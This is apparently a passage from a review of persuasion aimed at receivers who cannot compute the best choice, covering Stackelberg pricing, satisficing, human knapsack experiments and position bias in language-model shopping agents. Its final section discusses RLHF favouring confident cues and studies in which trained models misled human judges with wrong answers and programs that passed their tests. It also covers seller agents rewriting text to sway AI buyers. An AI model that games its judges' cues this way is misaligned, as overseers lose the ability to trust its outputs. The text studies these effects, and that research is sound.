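The closest published precedents come from Stackelberg pricing, in which a leader sets prices and a follower then decides what to buy. In *On Stackelberg Pricing with Computationally Bounded Customers*, Briest, Gualà and colleagues (2012) study followers who can't optimize exactly and instead run a publicly known approximation algorithm. They consider this assumption reasonable when the customers are software agents and the leader knows how they work. The leader changes prices, and beliefs about the state of the world play no part in the model.

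In their first problem, min-knapsack, a customer must buy objects with a total weight of at least W as cheaply as possible. Some objects have fixed prices and the leader prices the rest. The customer packs the objects in increasing order of price per unit of weight. Whenever an object brings the total weight to W or more, the customer lists the current set as a possible purchase, removes that object and continues. At the end, the customer buys the cheapest set on the list, which costs at most twice the minimum.

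Briest and colleagues give an example in which the leader exploits this rule almost to the limit. Suppose W is 100 and a competitor sells one object of weight 100 for 100. An exact customer would never spend more than 100, because the competitor's object is enough on its own. The leader has ninety-nine objects of weight 1 and one of weight 100. To exploit a greedy customer, the leader prices the small objects just below 1 each and the large one just below 100, with the small ones slightly cheaper per unit of weight. The customer packs all the small objects, falls one unit short, and adds the leader's large object. The only other set the customer considers replaces this object with the competitor's, which costs slightly more. The customer therefore pays almost 199.

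Briest and colleagues prove that finding the leader's best prices is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small. But they give a polynomial-time algorithm that earns at least 1/(2 + ε) of the maximum revenue for any fixed ε > 0. When the best prices would sell only a few of the leader's objects, the algorithm can try nearly all the relevant prices. Otherwise it uses near-uniform pricing, charging one rate per unit of weight for some of the objects and pricing the others too high to sell. If the leader offers only the objects that would sell at the best prices, and charges half their average rate, the customer still buys all of them or all but the smallest.

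Their other problem is set cover, in which the customer buys sets that together contain every element of a given list. In the simplest case, each element belongs to exactly two sets. For example, a customer must post a guard on at least one end of every street, and a guard at a junction covers all the streets that meet there. The customer uses a primal-dual method, taking the streets in a fixed order and setting aside money for each until the total for all the streets at one of its ends is enough to pay for a guard there. A leader who knows the order can run this method in advance and price each of their guards at exactly the amount the customer will have set aside. Briest and colleagues prove that these prices maximize revenue. If elements can belong to three sets, even approximating the maximum revenue to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard.

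In *On a Stackelberg Subset Sum Game*, Pferschy, Nicosia and Pacifici (2018) consider a leader who changes how much some items are worth to a greedy follower. They describe a bank that sells investment products to a client with a limited budget. All products originally return the same amount per unit of cost, so a product's cost also serves as its value. The bank may offer its own products at a lower return and keep the difference. The client buys products in descending order of return per unit of cost, and in a tie takes the more expensive product first.

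In their example, the client can spend 20. The market offers products that cost 12, 11, 10 and 4, and the bank offers products that cost 9, 8, 5 and 3. The bank makes its products costing 8 and 3 very slightly more attractive than the market's. The client buys these two first and has 9 left, which is enough for only one market product, the one costing 4. The client spends the remaining 5 on the bank's product costing 5, which offers almost no return, so the bank keeps nearly 5.

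The client ends up with products worth about 8 + 3 + 4 = 15. Without the bank, the greedy client would have bought the market products costing 12 and 4 and got 16, so the bank's offers harmed the client, much as the seller's message harmed the greedy buyer. An exact client would never accept less than 16, and the budget buys products worth at most 20, so the bank could keep at most 4 from such a client. It could get close to 4 by offering its product costing 8 at a value slightly above 4, and the client would buy that product together with the market product costing 12. The greedy rule therefore adds only about 1 to the bank's profit in this example.

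If the client could buy fractions of products, the greedy rule would always find the best choice. Pferschy and colleagues show that the bank would then earn nothing whenever the market's products could use up the whole budget, as they could here.

Knowing the follower's rule does not always make it easy to exploit. Suppose the client can spend M + b. The bank has small products that cost 2b in total and one large product that costs M, and the market has a single product that costs M + 1. If some of the small products together cost exactly b, the bank can get the client to buy them first. The client then has M left, which is enough for the bank's large product but not for the market's, and the bank keeps about M. If no such set exists, the bank can keep at most b − 1. The bank therefore has to solve the partition problem, which is NP-complete. Because M can be arbitrarily large, no polynomial-time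 method can guarantee the bank any fixed fraction of the best profit unless P equals NP. When costs are whole numbers and the budget c is moderate, the bank can still find the best offers among n products in time proportional to nc².

A greedy opponent can be easier to plan against than one who thinks ahead. In *The subset sum game revisited*, two players take turns packing their own items into a shared knapsack. Finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete against a hostile or selfish opponent, but only NP-complete against a greedy one. (PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.) In *On the Stackelberg knapsack game*, Pferschy, Nicosia and colleagues (2021) prove strong hardness results for the leader when the follower solves their own problem exactly, and give polynomial-time algorithms for some greedy followers.

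These theorems do not carry over directly to persuasion. A leader can make an item look better by cutting its price, but then earns less on each sale. A sender can make an item look better only some of the time, because if one message raises the probability that S is good above the prior, another message must lower it. The bank can also adjust each of its products separately, while a single message about the state may change the expected values of many goods at once. Both the leader and the sender, however, profit by moving their items to the right place in a ranking that the receiver follows too rigidly.

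### Long lists

A receiver given a long list may stop before reaching the best option. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, recounts a case from the airline industry. When American Airlines examined travel agents' bookings in 1981, it found that 53 percent were for the first flight listed and almost 92 percent were for a flight on the first screen. American owned the leading reservation system, Sabre. Smaller airlines accused American of manipulating the order of flights, and the US government began to regulate the display.

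In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon proposed a simple model of such behavior, which he called satisficing. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) defines it formally. The receiver has a threshold and takes the first option on the list that meets it. If none does, the receiver takes the last option.

A sender can influence a satisficer by choosing the order of the options and by giving information that moves an option across the threshold. Suppose a buyer's threshold is an expected value of 6. Item S is worth 10 if good and nothing if bad, and it is good with probability 0.3. The only other listing is worth 9 for certain.

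If S comes first, the seller has to raise p to 0.6, which is possible half the time. The buyer then gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5 on average, compared with 9 if the seller says nothing. An exact buyer would require p of at least 0.9, so S would sell only a third of the time. If S comes second, the satisficer stops at the other listing, so the seller's disclosures about S make no difference. If S comes last on a list with no satisfactory option, it sells every time without a message.

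Dividing the list into pages gives the sender no further influence over a satisficer. A receiver can choose from the whole list at once, or split it in two, choose from each part, and then choose between the two winners. Rubinstein and Salant call a choice rule partition independent if both methods always lead to the same choice. They prove that under every such rule, the receiver ranks the options, possibly with ties, and takes either the first or the last of those ranked highest. Satisficing is the case with two ranks, where the receiver takes the first satisfactory option or, if there is none, the last option on the list.

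Salant explains why a receiver might use such a rule by measuring how much the receiver must remember. In his model, the receiver reads the list once and has an internal state that records whatever matters from the options read so far. Satisficing needs only one possible state. Always choosing the best of n possible options needs n − 1, because the receiver must remember the best option so far. For a million homes, that is 999,999 possible states, even though one pass through the list is enough.

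Salant proves that any rule with fewer states than this is sensitive to order: for at least one pair of options, the receiver always takes whichever comes first, or always takes whichever comes second. This is because a receiver who ignores order can stop immediately at no more than one option, and needs a separate state to remember each of the others. A sender who controls the order can therefore sway any receiver with such a rule when the choice is between that pair. The theorem does not imply that the sender cares about that pair, or that the receiver loses much.

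With a limited number of states, the best rules are a flexible kind of satisficing, in which the threshold changes with the options the receiver has already seen. Moving an option toward the front of the list then makes it more likely to be chosen, except perhaps when it starts in last place, because last place also has an advantage.

Another of Salant's examples is a receiver who gives a bonus to the current favorite. With a bonus of 1.5, an option worth 2 that comes first will beat a later option worth 3, but not one worth 4. Suppose the buyer of S chooses this way. If S comes first, it stays the favorite when 10p + 1.5 is at least 9, so p has to reach only 0.75 and S sells with probability 0.4. If S comes second, no message can sell it, because it would have to be worth more than 10.5 and 10p is at most 10.

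### When the sender is unsure which heuristic the receiver uses

A scheme designed for one procedure can fail against another. In the second knapsack example, the scheme for the repaired greedy buyer raises p to 1/2, at which an exact buyer never takes S. The scheme for the exact buyer raises p to 5/6 and sells S with probability 0.36 to either buyer. If the buyer is greedy with probability q, the scheme for the greedy buyer sells S with probability 0.6q, so it is better only if q is above 0.6. In the first example, designing for a plain greedy buyer carries no such risk, because an exact buyer would not take S under any scheme.

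In *On Bilevel Optimization with Inexact Follower*, Zare, Prokopyev and Sauré (2020) study a leader who knows only that the follower uses one of a given set of algorithms. In their example, ignoring this uncertainty can increase the leader's loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The leader has two plans. One gives a loss of M whichever algorithm the follower uses, where M can be any large number. The other gives a loss of 2 if the follower is exact, but 2M + 1 if the follower is greedy, because a greedy follower takes a small item with a high value per unit of weight and leaves no room for a larger one.

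Zare and colleagues propose three ways for the leader to plan. The first is to prepare for the most damaging algorithm in the set. The second is to prepare for the Γ-th least damaging algorithm, where the leader chooses Γ. The third is to average over a probability distribution on the algorithms. In the second knapsack example, the first approach leads the seller to use the scheme that sells with probability 0.36. Under the second approach with Γ = 1, the seller assumes the more favorable buyer and raises p to 1/2. Under the third, the seller compares 0.6q with 0.36.

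A seller who has no idea what q is could also mix the two schemes. One message, sent with probability 0.216, raises p to 5/6. Another, sent with probability 0.24, raises p to 1/2, and a third reveals that S is bad. S then sells with probability 0.216 to an exact buyer and 0.456 to a greedy one. With either buyer, the probability of a sale is 0.144 lower than if the seller had known the buyer's type, and no other scheme has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

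These approaches require a list of possible algorithms. Chen and Lin, like Yang and Zhang, drop that requirement and assume only that the receiver's choice is close to the best. In pricing, Briest and colleagues show that a guarantee about the quality of the customer's choices doesn't let the leader guarantee any fraction of the possible revenue, even if the leader can test prices on the customer's algorithm. Their example is a customer who buys an unneeded item only at one particular price, which the leader doesn't know and has no chance of finding by testing. The item is cheap enough that buying it stays within the guarantee. Such a customer is artificial. If a buyer instead takes S whenever p is above some cutoff, a seller who can run the buyer's procedure on test beliefs can find the cutoff to within a thousandth in ten trials, by halving the range each time.

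The result of an ordinary heuristic can also depend heavily on details that are easy to miss, such as the order in which it processes the streets in the street example. Suppose three streets connect four junctions in a line. The leader sells the guard at the third junction. Guards at the first two cost 1 each, and one at the fourth costs 0.01. The customer's algorithm starts with the last street. If it takes the middle street next, the leader can charge 1.01. If it takes the first street next, the customer will pay no more than 0.01 for the leader's guard.

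A seller facing a satisficer may not know the buyer's threshold. Suppose S comes first, the other listing is worth 9, and the seller knows only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4 and 8. Raising p to 0.6 would persuade only half of buyers, so S would sell with probability 0.25. The seller does best by raising p to 0.8, which satisfies even the most demanding buyer and sells S with probability 0.375. A seller who knew each buyer's threshold would sell S with probability 0.52 on average. The seller's uncertainty raises the buyer's expected value from about 7.3 to 8.6, so a buyer may gain by keeping the threshold secret.

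## Experiments with people and language-model agents

A seller can exploit a buyer's heuristic only if the buyer's choices fall short of the best response, the seller can predict how they fall short, and the seller can use messages to benefit from the shortfall. Experiments support the first condition well and the second in part. Few of them include a sender, so there is much less evidence for the third.

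### People filling a knapsack

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, tested people on the knapsack problem. Twenty volunteers tried eight problems twice each, for a total of 320 attempts. The screen showed every item's value and weight and kept a running total, so participants didn't have to add. They had four minutes per attempt and earned up to $4, depending on how close their bundle's value came to the best possible. The experiment had no sender, and participants had all the information they needed from the start.

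Participants found the best bundle in 37.4 percent of attempts. They tried about 14 different bundles per attempt, and picking that many at random would have found the best one about 10 percent of the time. Across all attempts, the average bundle was worth 97.4 percent of the maximum, compared with 85.3 percent for a randomly filled knapsack. Since successful attempts reached the maximum, the unsuccessful ones must have fallen short by about 4 percent on average.

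A buyer with this record loses little value, but a seller who earns a commission on one item cares which items are in the bundle. In nearly two thirds of attempts, the bundle differed from the one an exact buyer would have chosen. As with the buyer whose basket was worth 200, the seller's item can be included or left out with only a small loss in value to the buyer.

The success rate ranged from 3 percent on the hardest problem to 74 percent on the easiest. Murawski and Bossaerts explain much of this variation with a measure called Sahni-k, named after an algorithm that tries every starting set of k items and fills the rest of the knapsack using the greedy rule. A problem's k is the smallest number for which this finds the best bundle. If the greedy rule works alone, k is 0. In the earlier example with a budget of 10, the greedy rule takes A and misses B and C, but it adds C if B is already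 in the knapsack, so k is 1.

Success fell as k rose. An earlier experiment with 124 participants and the same eight problems found the same relationship. Success also fell as the numbers of items and feasible bundles rose. It was not significantly related to the size of the table that an exact table-filling algorithm would need, probably because no participant could keep such a table in their head.

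The problems were small, with 10 to 12 items according to the review *Uncertainty and computational complexity*. Twelve items form only 4,096 sets, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. People therefore run out of memory and patience on problems much smaller than those that NP-hardness makes impractical for a computer. The experiment shows that a measure from computer science predicts where people fail, but not that they fail because the problem is NP-hard.

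Participants did not lose more money on harder problems. Across the eight problems, the average value of the submitted bundles was higher where fewer people found the best one (the correlation was 0.84). Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people put more effort into the harder problems, though they can't say how participants recognized them. Alternatively, some problems may have many bundles worth almost as much as the best one, so that people can easily find a good bundle but rarely find the best. Either way, a sender who makes a receiver's choice harder, for example by moving beliefs to where k is high, may change what the receiver picks without harming the receiver much.

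### How people search, and how far a seller could predict it

Participants tended to start like the greedy buyer, favoring items with the highest value per unit of weight early on. They then looked for improvements by replacing some items with others. On problems with a high k, people who swapped several items at a time were more successful.

Participants mostly removed items they had added recently. They rarely reconsidered an early pick, even when it did not belong in the best bundle, and Murawski and Bossaerts suspect that participants had forgotten why they chose it. If the first full bundle was far from the best one, the final bundle tended to be far from it too. A seller might be able to use this habit, although nobody in this experiment tried to influence the order in which participants added items. If good news moves an item to the top of the buyer's ranking, the buyer adds it first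 and may then keep it, as the greedy buyers who took S did.

The end of the search is harder to predict than the beginning. The average participant visited 3.6 percent of the feasible bundles, but the twenty together visited 42.1 percent. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that no single heuristic describes all the participants. On every problem, at least one participant found the best bundle quickly, so a seller who planned for a greedy buyer would sometimes face one who finds the best bundle.

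Participants also seem not to have known when they had found the best bundle. Of those who found it on their first attempt at a problem, 31.2 percent missed it on the second. Recognizing the best bundle requires ruling out all the others, and the same difficulty stops a buyer from checking whether a recommendation is obedient.

Longer attempts produced somewhat more valuable bundles but were no more likely to produce the best one, and most of the search time brought no gain. In *Not so smart?*, an experiment with a knapsack task of the same design, "smart" drugs made people try harder but lowered the quality of their effort.

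### Easy combinations that people miss

The knapsack participants were at least looking for a good combination. When a choice comes in separate parts, many people don't look for one, even if there are only four combinations to consider. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, gave participants two decisions on the same sheet of paper:

- In the first decision, A is a sure gain of £2.40, and B is a 25 percent chance of gaining £10.
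- In the second, C is a sure loss of £7.50, and D is a 75 percent chance of losing £10.

Someone who avoids risk with gains and takes risks with losses picks A and D. Together these give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.50, which is 10 pence better in either outcome, so anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer B and C to A and D.

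Of 53 participants who played for real money, 28 percent chose A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker wrote out the four combinations as a single choice for another 45 participants, and none of them chose A and D. They also surveyed a sample of the US population on the same pair of decisions, with hypothetical amounts of up to $1,000. There, 66 percent chose the dominated pair when the decisions were separate, and 6 percent did when the combinations were written out.

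Only the presentation differed between the groups, so this is strong evidence that people overlooked a better combination. In another pair of survey decisions, however, 29 percent still chose the dominated combination from the written list, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. Writing out the combinations is also practical only when there are few decisions.

This mistake is predictable enough to exploit. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a narrow bracketer can be led into a dominated pair of choices if adding a fixed sum to every outcome can change how much they would pay to avoid a risk. Someone who knew the bracketer's attitudes to risk could therefore design two decisions that together led the bracketer to give up money. This requires choosing the bracketer's options, which a sender in a persuasion game can't do.

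*Revealing Choice Bracketing* measured what the habit costs in a shopping task. Subjects bought "apples" and "oranges" in two separate parts, each with its own budget and prices, and the experimenters paid them

(2/5)(√apples + √oranges)² dollars

for the combined total. They had a table of payoffs, so they did not need to calculate square roots.

Subjects can earn more by combining the parts. For example, a shopper might have 8 tokens to spend at each of two stores. The first sells apples for 2 tokens and oranges for 1, and the second sells apples for 1 and oranges for 2. A narrow bracketer wants some of both fruits from each store and buys 1 apple and 6 oranges at the first, then 6 apples and 1 orange at the second. These 7 apples and 7 oranges earn $11.20. A shopper who considers the stores together buys 8 oranges at the first and 8 apples at the second, and earns $12.80. In the actual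 experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average from the two-part decisions than the subjects who combined them.

The share of narrow bracketers depends on how strict the test is. Only 40 to 43 percent of subjects made choices that fit narrow bracketing and not the alternative. The figure of about three quarters comes from assigning each subject to the model that fits best, allowing for some errors.

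Follow-up experiments online suggest that failing to look at both parts only partly explains narrow bracketing. A prompt to examine both parts led more subjects to do so, but had only a limited effect on how many combined them. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had looked at enough information to combine the parts but did not. A similar share in the shopping task used a calculator to work out the payoff of bundles that they could get only by combining the parts. These subjects had begun to think about the whole problem, and it was small enough to solve, so their mistake is weak evidence that people bracket narrowly because the full problem is too hard to compute.

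### Dominated insurance plans

People also choose dominated options when the stakes are large. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, describe a study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor of 23,894 employees at a US firm who chose from a large menu of health plans that differed only in premiums and cost sharing. A majority chose dominated plans, and the excess spending came to 24 percent of the premiums for the plans they chose.

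A plan is dominated if another leaves the employee better off no matter how much care they need. Suppose two plans differ only in their premiums and deductibles (what the employee pays before the insurance does). If one has a deductible that is $750 lower but costs $1,000 more in premiums, it is at least $250 worse in every case. Checking this takes one subtraction, although an employee with a long menu must first find the right pair of plans to compare. As in the bracketing experiments, the failure occurs on a problem that is easy in the formal sense.

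When a dominated option sells well, buyers are making mistakes, but the seller may not have planned for them. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimate that at roughly half the firms, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of health needs, with expected savings typically above $500 a year. They argue that these menus may arise because employers pass on the large difference in average cost between the two plans.

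### True reports that are hard to read

The experiment by Jin and colleagues does include a sender with a stake in the receiver's guess. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the sender. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10, which added up to the secret number. The receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. The 294 subjects played 30 rounds, switched roles at random, and learned the secret number after each round.

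The sender can't lie, and a receiver can always work out the true number by adding up the numbers in the report. If long reports leave receivers unsure, theory predicts that all senders with a number above 1 will use simple reports. A sender with a 10 gains by showing it plainly. Receivers should then conclude that a long report doesn't come from a sender with a 10, which gives a sender with a 9 a reason to use a simple report too, and so on down to 2. Economists call this process unraveling.

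Subjects played differently. When the secret number was 1 or 2, senders chose a report of at least 15 numbers more than 72 percent of the time. When it was 9 or 10, they chose a report of at most 5 numbers about as often. Receivers' median guess was correct for every secret number, but their average guess was 1.18 too high when the number was 1 and 0.94 too high when it was 2. Guesses were off by an average of 1.28 for the longest reports (1.01 excluding receivers who ran out of time) and 0.24 for reports of a single number.

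These errors let senders profit from complexity. Jin and colleagues measured how far each sender's expected payoff was above the lowest possible amount, and compared this with what the sender would have earned if receivers had known the secret number. Senders gained 71.4 percent when the number was 2 and lost 3.9 percent when it was 10. Receivers earned 30 to 33 percent less than if they had known every number.

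When the number was 1, senders' expected payoff was 51.6 percent below the highest they could have reached, mostly because they didn't always choose a long report. They still found a profitable pattern without any theory of the receiver's heuristic.

Difficulty with addition only partly explains why receivers lost. A receiver who gave up on the sum could still have guessed low, because complex reports usually came with low numbers. Jin and colleagues consider two reasons why receivers did not guess low enough. After the game, 12.6 percent of subjects overestimated the average number behind complex reports, which suggests that they did not understand why senders used them. On a separate test that required adding up 20 numbers, 33.8 percent overestimated how many answers they had got right. In the game, subjects who made either mistake guessed too high by a larger amount.

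Jin and colleagues then used the error rates from the test to predict the guesses in the game. A model in which receivers make arithmetic errors but hold correct beliefs does not reproduce the high guesses for middle numbers. Adding the naive receivers improves the predictions, but the model produces those high guesses only when it also includes overconfidence. By this account, receivers who can't do a computation reliably are most at risk when they overestimate their ability to do it.

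Feedback after every round did not end the practice. Jin and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which senders could withhold their information altogether. In those experiments, feedback did more to make receivers suspicious.

The experiment shows that senders can profit from a true message because receivers process it badly. The hard step in this game is reading the message, which requires adding 20 numbers, a trivial task for a computer. In the knapsack examples, the receiver reads the message easily and then struggles to choose. The sender in this game also chooses the report after seeing the state instead of committing to a scheme, so the gains do not measure what a sender could achieve in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

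### Language-model agents as shoppers

A buyer may also leave the choice to software. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store in which a language model views a page of eight products, in two rows of four, and puts one in the cart. They instructed the model to choose what would suit a typical person. For each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored".

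Most such choices have no correct answer, since the shopper's tastes are unknown. To test for clear mistakes, Allouah and colleagues also used pages on which the listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest listing about 9 percent of the time. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 almost 29 percent, and GPT-4o 71.7 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. All the models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

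A product's position on the page had a large effect on whether it was chosen. Allouah and colleagues estimated this effect with a formula of the same kind as quantal response. Their estimates imply the following chances of being chosen for eight identical products, which would each have a 12.5 percent chance if position did not matter.

| Model | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
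| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

Real stores often put popular products first, so an agent might reasonably take a high position as a sign of quality. But telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. The effect also persisted when they received a ranked list of product data instead of an image of the page, so the cause is not simply how the models read images. All three models preferred the top row, but a seller who paid for the top left corner would gain a great deal with GPT-4.1 and much less with Claude Sonnet 4.

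Such predictions can go out of date quickly. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and its purchases shifted considerably between products. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for later versions. A seller should therefore test the current version, which is much easier with software than with people because the seller can run the same agent on thousands of pages.

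Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI agent act for the seller, which received data on competitors' sales and rewrote the description of one product. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in 25 percent of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. These gains are substantial, since the average share with eight products on the page is 12.5 percent.

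This is direct evidence that a seller can gain by tailoring text to an AI buyer. However, the experiment measures only the total gain, not how much of it comes from the buyer's mistakes. A better description may tell the agent something useful, and a buyer who chose perfectly would respond to that too. To separate the gain due to information from the gain due to the heuristic, the experimenters would need to know which product the shopper should have bought.

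Choosing among eight products is also an easy problem. The agent sees all of them at once, so the experiment can't show whether it would accept the first adequate offer, as a satisficer would, or how it would cope with hundreds of options. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, covers more of the process. AI agents for customers and businesses search for each other, ask questions and possibly negotiate before making a purchase. Because the customers and businesses are synthetic, researchers can calculate how much value the customers gain and test how open the agents are to manipulation. In such a market, they could separately vary the number of sellers and the order of offers.

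### Putting a sender in front of a hard choice

None of these experiments has a sender who designs messages for receivers facing an intractable choice. The knapsack participants had no sender, the receivers of complex reports only had to add numbers, and the shopping agents had only eight products to compare. An experiment could combine a sender with an intractable choice as follows, although this design does not come from a published study.

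An experiment could use knapsack problems like those of Murawski and Bossaerts, with an added item S that is worth a lot in one state and nothing in the other. The seller would earn a commission whenever a participant packs S. After each message, the experimenter would tell participants the posterior probability that S is good, so that errors in applying Bayes' rule don't affect the result. Some participants would also get a program that displays the best bundle for that probability, and they would serve as the exact buyers.

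The seller would first need to learn from a separate group of participants how often unaided people pack S at each probability. The seller could then choose one scheme for people with the program and another for people without it. If each scheme is the best available for its group, the difference in sales between the two groups is the part of the seller's gain that comes from the heuristic. A further group with the program but no message would show how often S sells to an exact buyer who learns nothing.

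The heuristic part could be negative. Suppose the prior probability that S is good is 0.3 and an exact buyer packs S once the probability reaches 5/6, as in the second knapsack example. The seller can then sell S to exact buyers 36 percent of the time. Suppose also that unaided people never pack S when they know it is bad, pack it 50 percent of the time at a probability of 0.6, and pack it 80 percent of the time at 5/6. The seller then sells S to them 25 percent of the time by raising the probability to 0.6, or 29 percent of the time by raising it to 5/6. If these are the only options, the seller does worse than against exact buyers, even though people make many mistakes. If people instead packed S 70 percent of the time at a probability of 0.5, the seller could reach that probability with 60 percent of buyers and sell S 42 percent of the time.

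## Judges of AI outputs as receivers

A person who reviews a language model's code and a second model that grades answers during training both have to act on output of unknown quality. Both resemble the receiver in a persuasion game, though this is an analogy, not a published result.

| Persuasion game | Judging an AI output |
|---|---|
| State | The output's true quality, such as whether a program is correct |
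| Message | The output, with any explanation that comes with it |
| Posterior | The judge's belief about quality after reading |
| Action | A verdict, a grade or a choice among candidates |
| Sender's utility | The judge's approval, which training rewards |

Suppose accepting a correct program is worth +1 to a reviewer, accepting a faulty one −1, and rejecting 0. These are the apple buyer's payoffs, so the reviewer should accept a program that is correct with probability at least 1/2. The apple buyer could work out that probability with a single division, but a reviewer often can't. The program and its specification already determine whether it is correct, and the reviewer is uncertain only because the calculation would take too long. Unlike the knapsack buyer, who could easily value any one bundle but couldn't compare them all, the reviewer has only two actions to compare but has difficulty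 computing the value of accepting.

### Showing a flaw and excluding one

Suppose a program takes sixty yes-or-no inputs. Anyone can confirm that it fails on a given combination by running it once, but showing that it never fails means ruling out about 10¹⁸ combinations. Deciding whether such a program ever fails is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that there is in general no short proof that a program never fails, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Particular programs may still have short proofs, especially if their programmers wrote them to be easy to follow.

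Reviewers usually run only a few tests. If a bug affects 1 percent of inputs, ten random tests miss it about 90 percent of the time, and it takes 299 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. If the bug appears only on large inputs, no number of tests on small inputs will find it.

Choosing among many long outputs multiplies the work, as it did for the home buyer with a million listings. Stopping at the first output that seems right saves time but lets errors accumulate. If only 1 output in 100 is correct, and the judge passes every correct output and 5 percent of the incorrect ones, about five incorrect outputs pass for each correct one. Only about 17 percent of the outputs that pass are then correct.

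Some verdicts are combinatorial actions. A programmer who may accept any subset of forty proposed changes, some of which conflict, faces the same problem as the foundation with conflicting projects.

Judges who can't check everything rely on cues such as length, fluency, confidence and passed tests. These heuristics are often reasonable, because careful work tends to pass more tests than careless work. Other cues have less to do with quality. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), a model that judged debates on moral and other contested questions favored whichever debater spoke second, though that debater also had an extra chance to reply.

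### How training on approval reaches the cues

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a reward model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. When a language model provides the ratings instead, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

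A made-up example shows how this can favor cues. Suppose a model can't solve a certain kind of problem and always gives a wrong answer, either bare or with a confident explanation. Judges approve bare answers 30 percent of the time and confident ones 60 percent. At first, 10 percent of the answers are confident. In each round, a simple training rule multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e^(0.6 − 0.3), or about 1.35. After ten rounds, 69 percent of the answers are confident, and approval has risen from 33 to 51 percent although every answer is still wrong.

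The rule uses only the ratings. It does not require the model to have a theory of the judge, intend to deceive, or detect that its answers are wrong. The sellers who exploited a greedy buyer had to know the buyer's procedure, but here trial and error replaces that knowledge.

If the model could also give a correct answer, and judges approved correct answers 90 percent of the time, the same rule would favor correct answers most. So the effect of training a model on approval depends partly on whether the model can answer correctly.

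### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect with human judges and two small models. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges each had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

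Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but judges approved them more often. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Reading, task ratings | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
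| Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitated a cue reviewers used. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some of its faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests that reviewers wrote for them, which the model had never seen. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, which made reviewers depend more on testing. Reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more correct, and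 their remaining errors misled judges far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the reading result. They examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, and that the model in training saw only the passage's opening. In 86 to 88 percent of examples, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively.

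Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original pattern. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

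Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check long texts. But without the passage, the reward model can't check even the few sentences of it that a person could check in three minutes.

The programming result is better evidence about hard judgments, because the reviewers had the whole problem, the whole program and a way to run it. But the training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

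### A critic in front of a weaker judge

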